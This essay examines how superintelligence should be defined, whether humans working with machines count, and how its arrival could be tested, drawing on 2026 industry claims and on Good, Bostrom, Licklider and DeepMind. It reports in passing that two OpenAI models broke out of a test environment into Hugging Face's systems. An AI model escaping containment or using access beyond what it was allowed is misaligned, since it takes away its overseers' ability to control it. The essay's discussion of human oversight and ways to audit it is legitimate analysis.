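# Whether superintelligence should be defined as humans plus machines, and how to tell when it has arrived

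## What superintelligence means, and the three choices behind every definition

Superintelligence is intelligence well above the human level across nearly all fields. In a machine, it is usually called ASI, for artificial superintelligence. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades the mathematicians and philosophers who discussed it could leave the details open because nobody had built it. Some writers apply the word to people and capable machines working together, others only to a machine that outperforms people by itself. Depending on the definition, superintelligence is thousands of years old, arriving now or still to come. The details began to matter in 2026, when the heads of several AI companies announced that superintelligence, or something close to it, had arrived.

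### The claims of 2026

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke first, in a podcast that LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January. He said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, a point of no return. The singularity is, loosely, the moment when technology starts to improve so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. By 31 January his claim was more modest. Fortune (2026) quoted him as seeing only "the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI programs.

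In June 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) reports that he said on the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity." Days before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Elon Musk, usually Altman's opponent, agreed with him in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."

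In November the vocabulary shifted from singularity to superintelligence. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Two days later Musk replied to a post by the broadcaster Liv Boeree: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a web forum post copied from the news site Ticker, quotes the reply. Also on the 22nd, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's Superintelligence Labs, wrote, as a forecast and a warning, that "superintelligence is arriving". *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his argument that the models will be intelligent enough to automate AI research, but that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" still hold them back. Wang doubted that people could keep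 control of AI that builds its own successors without limit, and added after a public outcry that "this path is not inevitable".

The psychologist Gary Marcus had already replied to the summer's claims in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant, so he considered the possible meanings in turn. If the singularity is the point where technology escapes human control, it has not arrived, because people can still switch the machines off. If it is the merger of humans with computers that the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted, that has plainly not happened either. If it means a machine that surpasses any human expert, the machine ought to manage the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus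 counted no more than two that current AI could do. His count predates the Riemann proof, so it is a poor guide to what machines could do by December. His complaint about definitions still applies, since Musk's November post did not contain one either.

In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed the Hugging Face break-in on a badly sealed test environment. He described the models' work there as "a very tedious pile of script kiddie automation", the sort of thing an unskilled hacker does with ready-made tools. He granted that AI is slowly coming to do most of the work of improving AI, but people have always used tools to make better tools. If he is right about the break-in, it isn't evidence of superintelligence. His objection doesn't affect the mathematics, which Musk had also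 cited. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, objected in November on different grounds. According to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, he said current systems still cannot do physical and practical tasks that any child learns.

These people are disagreeing about different things. Altman made a claim about the pace of change, Marcus tested that claim against a list of expert tasks, and LeCun was thinking of what a child can do with their hands.

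### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

The oldest definition in common use is from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

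Good's argument describes a level of ability and a process that begins once a machine reaches that level. Later writers separated the two, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was chiefly interested in the process. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* popularised the word "singularity", which people had linked to John von Neumann since the 1950s. Vinge expected the change to come "faster than any technical revolution seen so far", perhaps surprising even the researchers who set it off. In one of the essay's routes to superhuman intelligence, computers and their users become so closely linked that one could fairly call the users superhumanly intelligent.

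In 1997, Nick Bostrom returned to defining superintelligence by its level of ability. He described it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields (quoted in *Superintelligence*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala). He left open what the intellect is made of, but excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and that one human brain outperforms them at many things, such as holding a conversation.

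In his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote of an intellect that thinks far better than humans do in nearly every field of interest. "The best human brains" had become "humans", which is vaguer. He also separated three forms that such an intellect might take:

- *Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. A simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
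- *Collective superintelligence* is a system of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. An example would be a scientific community a million times larger than today's and well enough organised to use its size.
- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. It would grasp things that no number of people could work out, much as no number of chimpanzees could work out calculus.

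The collective form is in tension with the 1997 exclusion of companies. Bostrom sets its threshold so high that no present company or scientific community meets it, but his description doesn't require the lesser minds to be machines.

### Four things that the dispute runs together

Machines have had *superhuman skill in one field* for decades. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and since 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of proteins in minutes or hours where laboratory work could take years. Neither system could do the other's task. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a machine roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, though it need not be outstanding at any of them. *General superintelligence* requires both that breadth and superhuman skill. When Musk writes that AI is "already superhuman at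 many things", he describes something between a chess computer and the intellect Bostrom describes, but he doesn't say how many things would be enough.

The term *singularity* describes a course of events, while the other terms describe what a system can do. The events and the capability can each occur without the other. A machine could outperform every living expert while a shortage of chips kept its makers from building a successor. Or millions of copies of a human-level machine might advance research faster than anyone could follow, even if no single copy were cleverer than a good scientist.

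In a well-known rebuttal of Altman, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Kai Riemer and Peter (2026) say Vinge's singularity involves a machine that exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. They object that a language model cannot change while it runs, because training fixes the numbers inside it, and breaking into Hugging Face did not alter them. Bostrom takes a milder line in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then does the same, but he compares today's models to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Both observations count against a singularity, but they don't settle whether a machine is superintelligent, because a machine can perform well without learning as it runs, just as a chess program can win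 a match without learning anything during it.

People also disagree about what a singularity would look like to those living through it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Kurzweil's version, an unmistakable break, with Altman's "gentle" one, which starts while people are in charge and daily life seems normal. Each new machine ability can be taken as further confirmation of Altman's version, and it is hard to think what would count against it. A definition of superintelligence can be easier to test, because we can measure performance once we know whose performance to measure and whom to compare it with.

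### The system, the comparison group and the bar

Anyone who defines superintelligence has to make three choices, whether or not they notice making them.

One choice is *what counts as the system*. Good had a machine in mind, while Vinge allowed for people joined to machines. The Riemann proof raises this choice in practice, since a mathematician and a model produced it together. Sola (2026), in *Superintelligence*, warns that crediting Claude alone would erase Alpöge's part in choosing which leads to follow. Autonomy is part of the same choice, though some commentators, including Zoom Tech, list it as a separate requirement. If a machine needs somebody to direct it, the machine is only part of the system that did the work, and one has to decide whether to count that person too.

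Another choice is *the comparison group*, the people the system must outperform. They might be typical people, the best experts, a large organisation, or people who have AI of their own. Musk changed the comparison group within two months. On 23 September, Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, reported his forecast that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. On 19 October the group was "most people", according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026). On 22 November he said superintelligence had arrived. Perhaps the Riemann proof led him to bring his forecast forward by a year. If not, he was using the word for something less than a machine that surpasses people in every field. The term had also become more ambiguous, because the US government had by then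 adopted "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Musk planned to copy that usage in the name of his own AI unit, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*.

The last choice is *how broadly the system must win, and by how much*. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that being very good at "even a large number of" things is not enough for a singularity, which has "got to be good at everything". *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes part of Wang's post, which describes a machine "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". That description makes the breadth clear but gives no unit for the margin. A machine can be a thousand times faster or cheaper than a translator, but it is hard to say what would make a diagnosis a thousand times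 better than a good doctor's.

Riemer and Peter argue that human and machine intelligence are so unlike that the question of which is greater "does not compute", because there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing. They are right that no single number is enough, since a machine can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, an unevenness that researchers call jaggedness. But they also write that AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract, so they do accept comparisons on individual tasks. A definition can therefore count the tasks on which the machine does better, though people may still disagree about which tasks to include and how many are enough.

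Suppose a firm of 50 engineers writes warehouse software with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The engineers and agents together finish 60 projects a month. Fifty equally good engineers without AI finish 10, and the agents finish 15 without people to pick the projects or talk to the customers. We will start with a rule under which a system is superintelligent if it does the firm's kind of work at least five times as fast as 50 unaided engineers, then change one part of the rule at a time.

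| What changes | The comparison | Result | Superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Engineers with agents against 50 unaided engineers | 6 times as fast | Yes |
| The system | Agents alone against 50 unaided engineers | 1.5 times as fast | No |
| The comparison group | Engineers with agents against 50 others with the same agents | Equal | No |
| The breadth | As in the top row, but across nearly all fields | The firm cannot treat patients or negotiate treaties | No |
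| The margin | As in the top row, but at least ten times as fast | 6 times as fast | No |

The office, the people and the software are the same in every row. The rule can also err in the other direction, by passing groups that use no AI. Say that the best engineer in the world, working alone, finishes one project every two months. The 50 engineers without any AI are 20 times as fast as that one person, so they pass. The workshop that built a medieval cathedral would also pass if it were compared with its best mason. A definition that counts people as part of the system, without making superintelligence as old as organised work, has to widen the range of tasks or compare the system with large organisations instead of individuals. Bostrom did both when he required a collective superintelligence to far exceed every existing system across many general fields.

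## Definitions that count people as part of the system

Writers who count people as part of a superintelligence do so for different reasons. Some hold that companies, markets and democracies are already superintelligent. Some predict that the next large gain in intelligence will come from people and machines organised together. Others aim for research in which people and AI make each other more capable. Many essays shift from one of these claims to another, though none follows from the rest. For example, someone can believe that a company is cleverer than anyone on its staff and still expect a machine working alone to overtake both.

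### Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of treating a person and a computer as one thinking system dates from around 1960. *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), compared the partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva feeds inside the tree. Licklider had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. He once spent several hours making the results of six experiments comparable, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested a division of labour: computers would search, calculate and plot, while people chose the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

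Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines alone would probably do most of the thinking in the distant future, and he recommended symbiosis for the "fairly long interim" before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider thought this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

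In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart was more interested in where the intelligence of such a partnership is located. He first analysed a computer at successively lower levels, from the program to the machine's commands, circuits and transistors. No single part was intelligent, so he concluded that the computer's ability came from how its parts were organised. He thought the same was true of a trained person who uses language, tools and methods. In his view, if better tools let that person solve harder problems, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, and the person's native intelligence is unchanged.

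To show how much depends on tools, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and he had to make it larger to hurry. He supposed that a civilisation with no better pencil would have kept different records, and so organised its commerce and government differently. He thought it followed that people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries.

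*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes a common distinction between enhancing a person and giving them a tool. A calculator does the mathematics for its user without making them any better at it. A human-plus-machine system could therefore be superintelligent even if no person in it is.

### Companies, markets and democracies

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk on 19 November 2025, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave the examples of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own".

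Weyl explained these capabilities by what economists call common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In "The Emperor's New Clothes" each onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but the crowd cannot act on this until a child laughs and everyone realises that the others see it too. Weyl's industrial example was Kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement. Managers gave factory workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, and the workers used it to improve their own steps without anyone having to understand everything about the car.

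Weyl applied this to AI, which he regards as one more way to map and extend the relationships between people. He concluded that engineers who build AI as something separate make it dangerous, because it lacks the feedback that keeps a system stable, and less useful, because it has no place in how people work. When he repeated the talk on 1 December, he added that groups can lose their intelligence. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute, his examples were government-backed commenters in China who flood social platforms with distraction, and Western users who badly misjudge how far their political opponents tolerate violence. Individuals in such a society may be well informed while the society becomes less able to act together.

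Weyl makes a good case that groups can do what individuals cannot, but it is less clear why this amounts to *super*intelligence. He told his discussant at Harvard that it matters more whether a system monitors itself and responds to information by its own internal logic than whether it can complete a task as a human would. A definition based on this sets no level of performance to exceed. The abstract of *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025) applies the term both to religions and markets, which it calls "real superintelligences", and to a "collectively self-aware global superintelligence" that it invites people to become together with their machines and environment. The global one evidently does not exist yet, so even on Weyl's account one could watch for its arrival.

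Thomas Malone, who directs the Center for Collective Intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls such groups superminds. He defines a supermind in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Human-Computer 'Superminds' Are Redefining the Future of Work* as "a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent". He uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals, and he observes that almost every human achievement, even making a turkey sandwich, takes a group. Malone argues in his 2018 book *Superminds* that groups can be far smarter than individuals, but his definition doesn't require them to be. A committee that decides worse than its best member would still be a supermind if it seemed intelligent.

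Malone has also tried to measure the intelligence of groups. In an interview with Asian Management Insights, he described a test that he and his colleagues built using the statistical methods psychologists use for individuals. A single factor predicted how well a group would do across a wide range of tasks, and it was only weakly related to the average intelligence of the members. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people and a few people didn't dominate the conversation. This is good evidence that groups have an ability of their own. But the test compares groups with each other, so a high score doesn't show that a group is far more capable than the best individual.

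Malone wants groups that include computers to act more intelligently than "any person, group, or computer has ever done before". This is a much stricter standard than seeming intelligent, and a company does not meet it just by being a company. In 2018 Malone expected people to provide the general intelligence, since machines had none, and machines to provide specialised skills and knowledge. He had in mind systems like IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by having thousands of small programs propose answers and vote on them. This division of labour fits Watson better than a model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

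### A society of people and agents

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), a short essay by three researchers linked to a Google team, gives the fullest statement of the prediction that the next leap in intelligence will be social. In its account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language then let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy put some of that knowledge into institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, so the accounting system was, in the essay's words, "functionally more intelligent than he was". The three researchers infer that earlier intelligence explosions came from new kinds of group, without any upgrade to individual brains.

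Companies train language models on the written record of this social life, and Evans and colleagues find something social in the models' reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The chains read like a discussion among several speakers who question and check one another. By strengthening this pattern, the researchers showed that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. The pattern also developed on its own when training rewarded only correct answers.

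They conclude that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of minds rather than one colossal machine. These societies will be full of what they call "centaurs", combinations of people and AI such as one person directing many agents or one AI serving many people. Eight billion humans will interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. A population of that size needs institutions, so they propose fixed roles like those of judge and jury in a courtroom, and government AI systems that audit companies' AI systems.

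The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. For primates, Evans and colleagues cite Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which links larger groups to larger brains, so in that case individual hardware did improve. The experiments are more persuasive, but they show only that debate helps reasoning, and the debate took place inside a single model with no person involved. A machine that contains its own society might depend less on human society. In a system with a trillion agents, humans would also make up less than 1 per cent of the minds. Evans and colleagues write that "humans remain in the loop", but this is a recommendation about how to design institutions. Their evidence doesn't imply that a society without people would be less intelligent.

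### Co-superintelligence as a goal

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta's research laboratory FAIR openly recommend that people and AI work together. The field aims to build AI that improves itself without people, which they consider dangerous because such a system might pursue the wrong goal or fall into the wrong hands. They also doubt that AI will be mature enough to manage it soon. They argue that working together should be quicker, because people and AI are good at different things, and that it leaves people able to steer.

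Weston and Foerster base their case for speed on how AI research has advanced. Progress has often come from pairing new data with a new method, as when researchers trained the neural network AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each such advance took human researchers years of small results and dead ends. An AI that was good at research collaboration could shorten the search for the next one. AI became good at coding because developers worked on coding specifically, and Weston and Foerster want similar work on collaboration, with benchmarks and training data for choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors.

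Weston and Foerster use "co-superintelligence" to mean AI helping people to achieve abilities "beyond our current ones". The term is a reasonable name for a benefit but would make a poor threshold, because a good dictionary also gives people abilities they did not have before. It also doesn't replace the sense of superintelligence that refers to machines alone. Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end where the self-improving route would, in "a superintelligence system with ability to self-improve", but with people having guided each step. They also expect AI to surpass humans by a large margin on every task metric in the long run.

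This is in tension with their wish for people always to be a "necessary" part of economic, scientific and other decisions. If machines do better at every task, people cannot be necessary for good performance. They could still be necessary because a society has decided that only people may settle certain questions, as a defendant may insist on a jury even if a machine would weigh the evidence better. That would be a political fact about the system, which we could not discover by measuring its intelligence.

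In *Import AI 437*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is sympathetic to the goal but suspects that it may not be achieved. He asks whether researchers who see automated AI research coming are "articulating their anxiety in the form of a position", and answers "Perhaps." His remark is about motive, so it doesn't affect the argument for steering, but it does bear on the claim that collaboration is faster, which holds only while people can contribute something the machine lacks.

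### "Humanist" and "personal" superintelligence

Two companies use phrases that sound like human-plus-machine definitions but aren't. One is Microsoft, whose head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He says that AGI matches human performance at all tasks and that superintelligence goes far beyond it. This is an ordinary definition based on the machine alone. The word "humanist" describes what the machine is for and what it may do. Suleyman wants AI that stays controllable and "firmly in service to humanity".

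Suleyman's medical example is Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which reached 85 per cent on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where human doctors reach about 20 per cent at most. The doctors are a comparison group, not part of the system. Suleyman does depart from the usual definition by preferring systems that each cover one domain, because he thinks they are easier to contain. A humanist superintelligence might therefore be superhuman in medicine and useless at anything else.

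Meta uses "personal" to describe who owns a superintelligence. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them reach their own goals. He contrasted this with rivals who, he said, would direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a much longer letter of August 2026, develops the promise into a theory about the balance of power. It argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, whereas if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. The lawyer in this example is superintelligent whoever the client is, and the client does not become part of the superintelligence by hiring it.

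Zuckerberg also accepts that competition will force AI companies to let some systems improve themselves. These systems would pursue their own goals, and he proposes to keep them in check by having people direct the "significant majority" of the world's machine intelligence. He calls the self-directed systems superintelligences too, so human direction cannot be part of what he means by the word.

### Whether a company is clever enough to count

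The best reason for counting people is that unaided individuals achieve very little. No engineer could design an airliner alone, and it is artificial to compare a machine with an expert who has no colleagues, instruments or library. Even when a machine solves a problem, people have usually chosen the problem and checked the answer. Licklider foresaw that human and machine contributions would often be impossible to separate neatly.

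Much of this argument, though, is about what to compare a machine with. If human intelligence is collective, as Evans and colleagues maintain, then a machine that outperforms one scientist has not yet outperformed human intelligence, and should be measured against a laboratory or a whole field. One can accept that and still judge the machine by itself. Counting people as part of the superintelligent system requires a further argument that the arrival of the combination is what matters.

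Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, argues that companies are superhuman only at work they can split among many people. Boeing designs a far better aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than find its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of people from all over the world.

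Making a group much larger improves its best plan relatively little. Suppose that each member proposes one plan, that the quality of the plans follows a bell curve, and that the group always recognises the best one. With 1,000 members, the best plan will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations better than the typical plan. With a million members, it will be about 4.9 standard deviations better, so a thousandfold increase in membership widens the gap by only about half. Real groups do worse because their members think alike and often fail to recognise the best idea.

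AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, adds that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute. It also doubts that ten thousand average physicists could have invented general relativity, as Einstein did. Malone uses Einstein to make the opposite point, because Einstein built on a vast amount of work by others. Both are right about the history, since Einstein relied on other people's physics but took a step that nobody else had taken. This is some evidence that organisations are superhuman at accumulating knowledge but roughly human at having a single very good idea. A reader replying to AISafety.info saw no reason why organising people cleverly enough could not overcome this limit. Perhaps it could, but nobody has yet produced such an organisation from people alone.

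These objections are weaker for a company that uses AI. Arbital says companies have no basic speed advantage over their staff, because adding people does not make any one of them think faster. An AI agent that writes code in seconds removes that limit for coding. The company as a whole speeds up to the extent that its employees stop doing the steps that have to be fast.

### Three objections to the wide definition

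If ordinary companies qualify as superintelligence, so would the Sumerian grain office and the temple that ran it, and superintelligence arrived before the Bronze Age. That answer doesn't help someone who asks whether it arrived in November 2026 and wants to know if anything changed then. Weyl would probably accept this and call the question a bad one, since he wants people to improve the collective systems they already have. That is a fair reply from a reformer, but people trying to detect the new thing would still have to invent a word for it and then argue about its definition.

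More worryingly, a combined score does not show who is in charge. Licklider observed in 1960 that in some large military computer systems, the human operators did mainly what engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and denied that they were symbiotic. In the earlier example of a software firm whose 50 engineers and their agents finish 60 projects a month, the engineers might choose the projects and reject half of the agents' designs, or they might approve whatever appears on the screen. The firm could finish 60 projects either way, so a definition based only on output would not distinguish the two cases.

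People who favour mixed systems generally assume that humans will keep setting the goals. Malone told Asian Management Insights that "we will probably still want" them to. Licklider was more guarded, and wrote that people would do so "at least in the early years". But people who want to set the goals may not be able to. An overseer who cannot follow the machine's reasoning may keep the formal right to refuse but have no good basis for using it.

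The wide definition can also be used to reassure. The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations are already intelligent because they have preferences and a great deal of power to pursue them. It implies that humanity has long lived with superhuman intelligences and can live with more. Arbital calls this kind of reasoning "precedented therefore harmless". Calling both superintelligences does not make a machine as safe as a company, which consists of people who would object to being killed, moves at human speed, and is surrounded by rivals and governments of similar ability. A machine could lack all of these restraints. It could also copy itself and rewrite its own methods, neither of which a company can do to its staff.

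This is an objection to one use of the definition, and not everyone who holds it uses it that way. Weyl thinks that AI cut off from people is dangerous, and Weston and Foerster propose collaboration because self-improving AI alarms them. Arbital's complaint applies equally to people who change the subject by saying that corporations are the real danger.

### A stricter version

A high enough bar answers the objection about antiquity. Bostrom requires a collective superintelligence to far exceed every existing system, and Malone similarly hopes for groups that outdo any earlier person, group or computer. Combining the two gives a usable rule that a system of people and machines is superintelligent if it far exceeds any earlier organisation across nearly all fields. Neither the Sumerian grain office nor a present-day company without AI meets this standard, but one can try to find out whether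 a company with AI does.

The test needs a fixed date for "earlier". A mixed organisation would only tie with a present-day rival that had the same AI, as the software firm did. The comparison group could therefore be the best organisations of 2021, before most of them used language models. Evaluators would choose tasks, such as designing an aircraft, planning a vaccine trial, proving a theorem and drafting a treaty, from perhaps twenty fields. They would give both sides the same budget and number of staff, so that neither could win just by being larger. The mixed organisation might have to do equally good work in a fifth of the time in at least eighteen fields to pass. Those numbers are arbitrary, but evaluators could agree on them in advance.

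Evaluators can't test an organisation from 2021 today, and both substitutes have faults. They could use historical records of how long similar projects took, but laws, prices and scientific knowledge have changed since. Or they could pay good teams to work today without AI. This would give a cleaner comparison, but it is expensive, and after some years it will be hard to find people who still work well that way. The group intelligence test that Malone described is cheaper, and researchers could give it to mixed teams, but it was designed to rank groups, so they could not use it to tell whether one group is five times as capable as another.

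The choice of tasks matters as much as the comparison. If all twenty could be split into small pieces, the test would measure the ability to divide up work, which companies have always been good at. AISafety.info's examples suggest adding some tasks that require a very fast response and others that require a single new idea that no amount of parallel effort produces. For the second kind, the evaluators would need problems that strong organisations had tried and failed to solve before 2021, because a problem that nobody had tried might be easy.

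To address the objection about control, evaluators would have to keep a record separate from the score. They could log who chose each goal, how often people overruled the machine, and whether people's changes improved or worsened the result. They could also plant bad proposals to see whether people catch them. An organisation whose staff approve every proposal, including the planted ones, is a humanly extended machine in Licklider's sense, however well it scores.

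Even this version cannot show that the people belong in the system, because an organisation's machine might be capable enough to pass without them. The speed tasks make this more likely, since people can contribute little to a task that takes a second.

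## Definitions that judge the machine alone

If an organisation's machine could pass every test without the staff, the machine would be superintelligent by itself. This is the kind of superintelligence Good had in mind in 1965. Definitions of this kind still compare the machine with people, but they differ in how many people it has to beat and what tools those people may use.

### From one expert to every expert

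Alan Thompson, who keeps a running checklist of AI milestones, sets the lowest bar. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024) defines superintelligence as a machine that performs at the level of a human expert in practically any field. No person can match the experts in tax law, botany, bridge design and nearly everything else, so such a machine would be above human level in one sense even if it never outdid a specialist.

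*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that opposes building superintelligence, describes a similar machine that would do every kind of thinking the most capable people do, without help or oversight. The essay calls this full AGI and reserves "superintelligence" for something that outperforms the collective expertise of humanity. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligence or AGI.

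A stricter definition requires the machine to outperform every individual human. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) put this at the top of their "Levels of AGI" scale. Above the lowest level, the scale compares a machine only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate people.

| Level | Minimum performance | Example in a single field |
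|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | Better than half of skilled adults | Siri |
| Expert | Better than 90 per cent of them | Grammarly |
| Exceptional | Better than 99 per cent of them | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate breadth separately, as either narrow or general. Only a general system at the top level is a superintelligence, so AlphaFold, which is superhuman but narrow, does not qualify. General means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They also grade autonomy separately, so a machine could be superintelligent even if people directed everything it did. They assess what a machine could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work, so a machine that could do a judge's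 job would get credit for it even in a country that allows only human judges.

A rating of "better than everyone" has to hold only over most tasks, and Morris and colleagues decline to say how many. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people's abilities are uneven too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose criticism appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object to having only two grades of breadth and propose five. The top rating also ignores the size of the lead, so a machine that narrowly beat the best person at each task would get the same rating as one that beat everyone by a wide margin.

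### Better than a whole research field

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), compares the machine with large groups of experts, because a machine could be better than any living engineer and still be worse than Boeing at designing an aircraft. To count as a superintelligence, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The experts have only the technology and accumulated culture, such as textbooks, that existed in 2010. The machine must also be faster by a factor of about ten or more, and it must meet these standards in virtually every domain of human activity.

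The group is about the size of a large corporation or an entire specialised research field. If it has 30,000 members, they put in 300,000 years of expert work, and the machine has one year to do better. The machine may be large too, because Genewein and colleagues count millions of copies of a model working in parallel as one system.

The DeepMind definition compares the machine with the best that humanity could achieve on the task, whether through one brilliant individual or a group of the ideal size. Adding people doesn't help at Go, so the machine has to beat the world champion. At aircraft design, it has to beat a group larger than Boeing.

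Nobody can hold this contest, just as nobody can test an organisation from 2021 today, and an estimate from historical records would be rough for any problem that few people had tried. Genewein and colleagues offer the numbers to illustrate an informal definition, not as a test. The numbers are still useful because they rule out a good deal. A machine that matches an expert in every field meets Thompson's definition but falls far short of this one.

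### Why the experts are stuck in 2010

People get more capable as their tools and education improve, so the standard "better than people" keeps rising. Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the comparison group could use any technology it managed to invent. The group could then build a superintelligence and give it the problem, so people would match any machine at any task and no machine could ever be superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues fix the date at 2010 and the time at ten years to rule this out, because they judge that such a group could not build a superintelligence and then have it do the work.

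*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the related argument that "human-level" has no definite reference point, because people differ in their education and access to tools, and the phrase sets no budget of time or resources. The DeepMind bar fills some of these gaps by specifying the number of people, their skill, the years and the date. It doesn't specify their money or computing power, which would matter a great deal in particle physics but hardly at all in philosophy.

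It is also unclear how far the experts may improve on the technology of 2010. Real researchers who started from that technology had AlphaFold ten years later. If the imaginary group may do the same, a machine that predicts protein shapes has to beat AlphaFold, but it faces a much easier test if the group has to keep its 2010 software. The remark that ten years would not be enough to build a superintelligence suggests that the experts are free to invent things. That freedom makes the bar higher than it first appears, especially for problems that a specialised program can solve.

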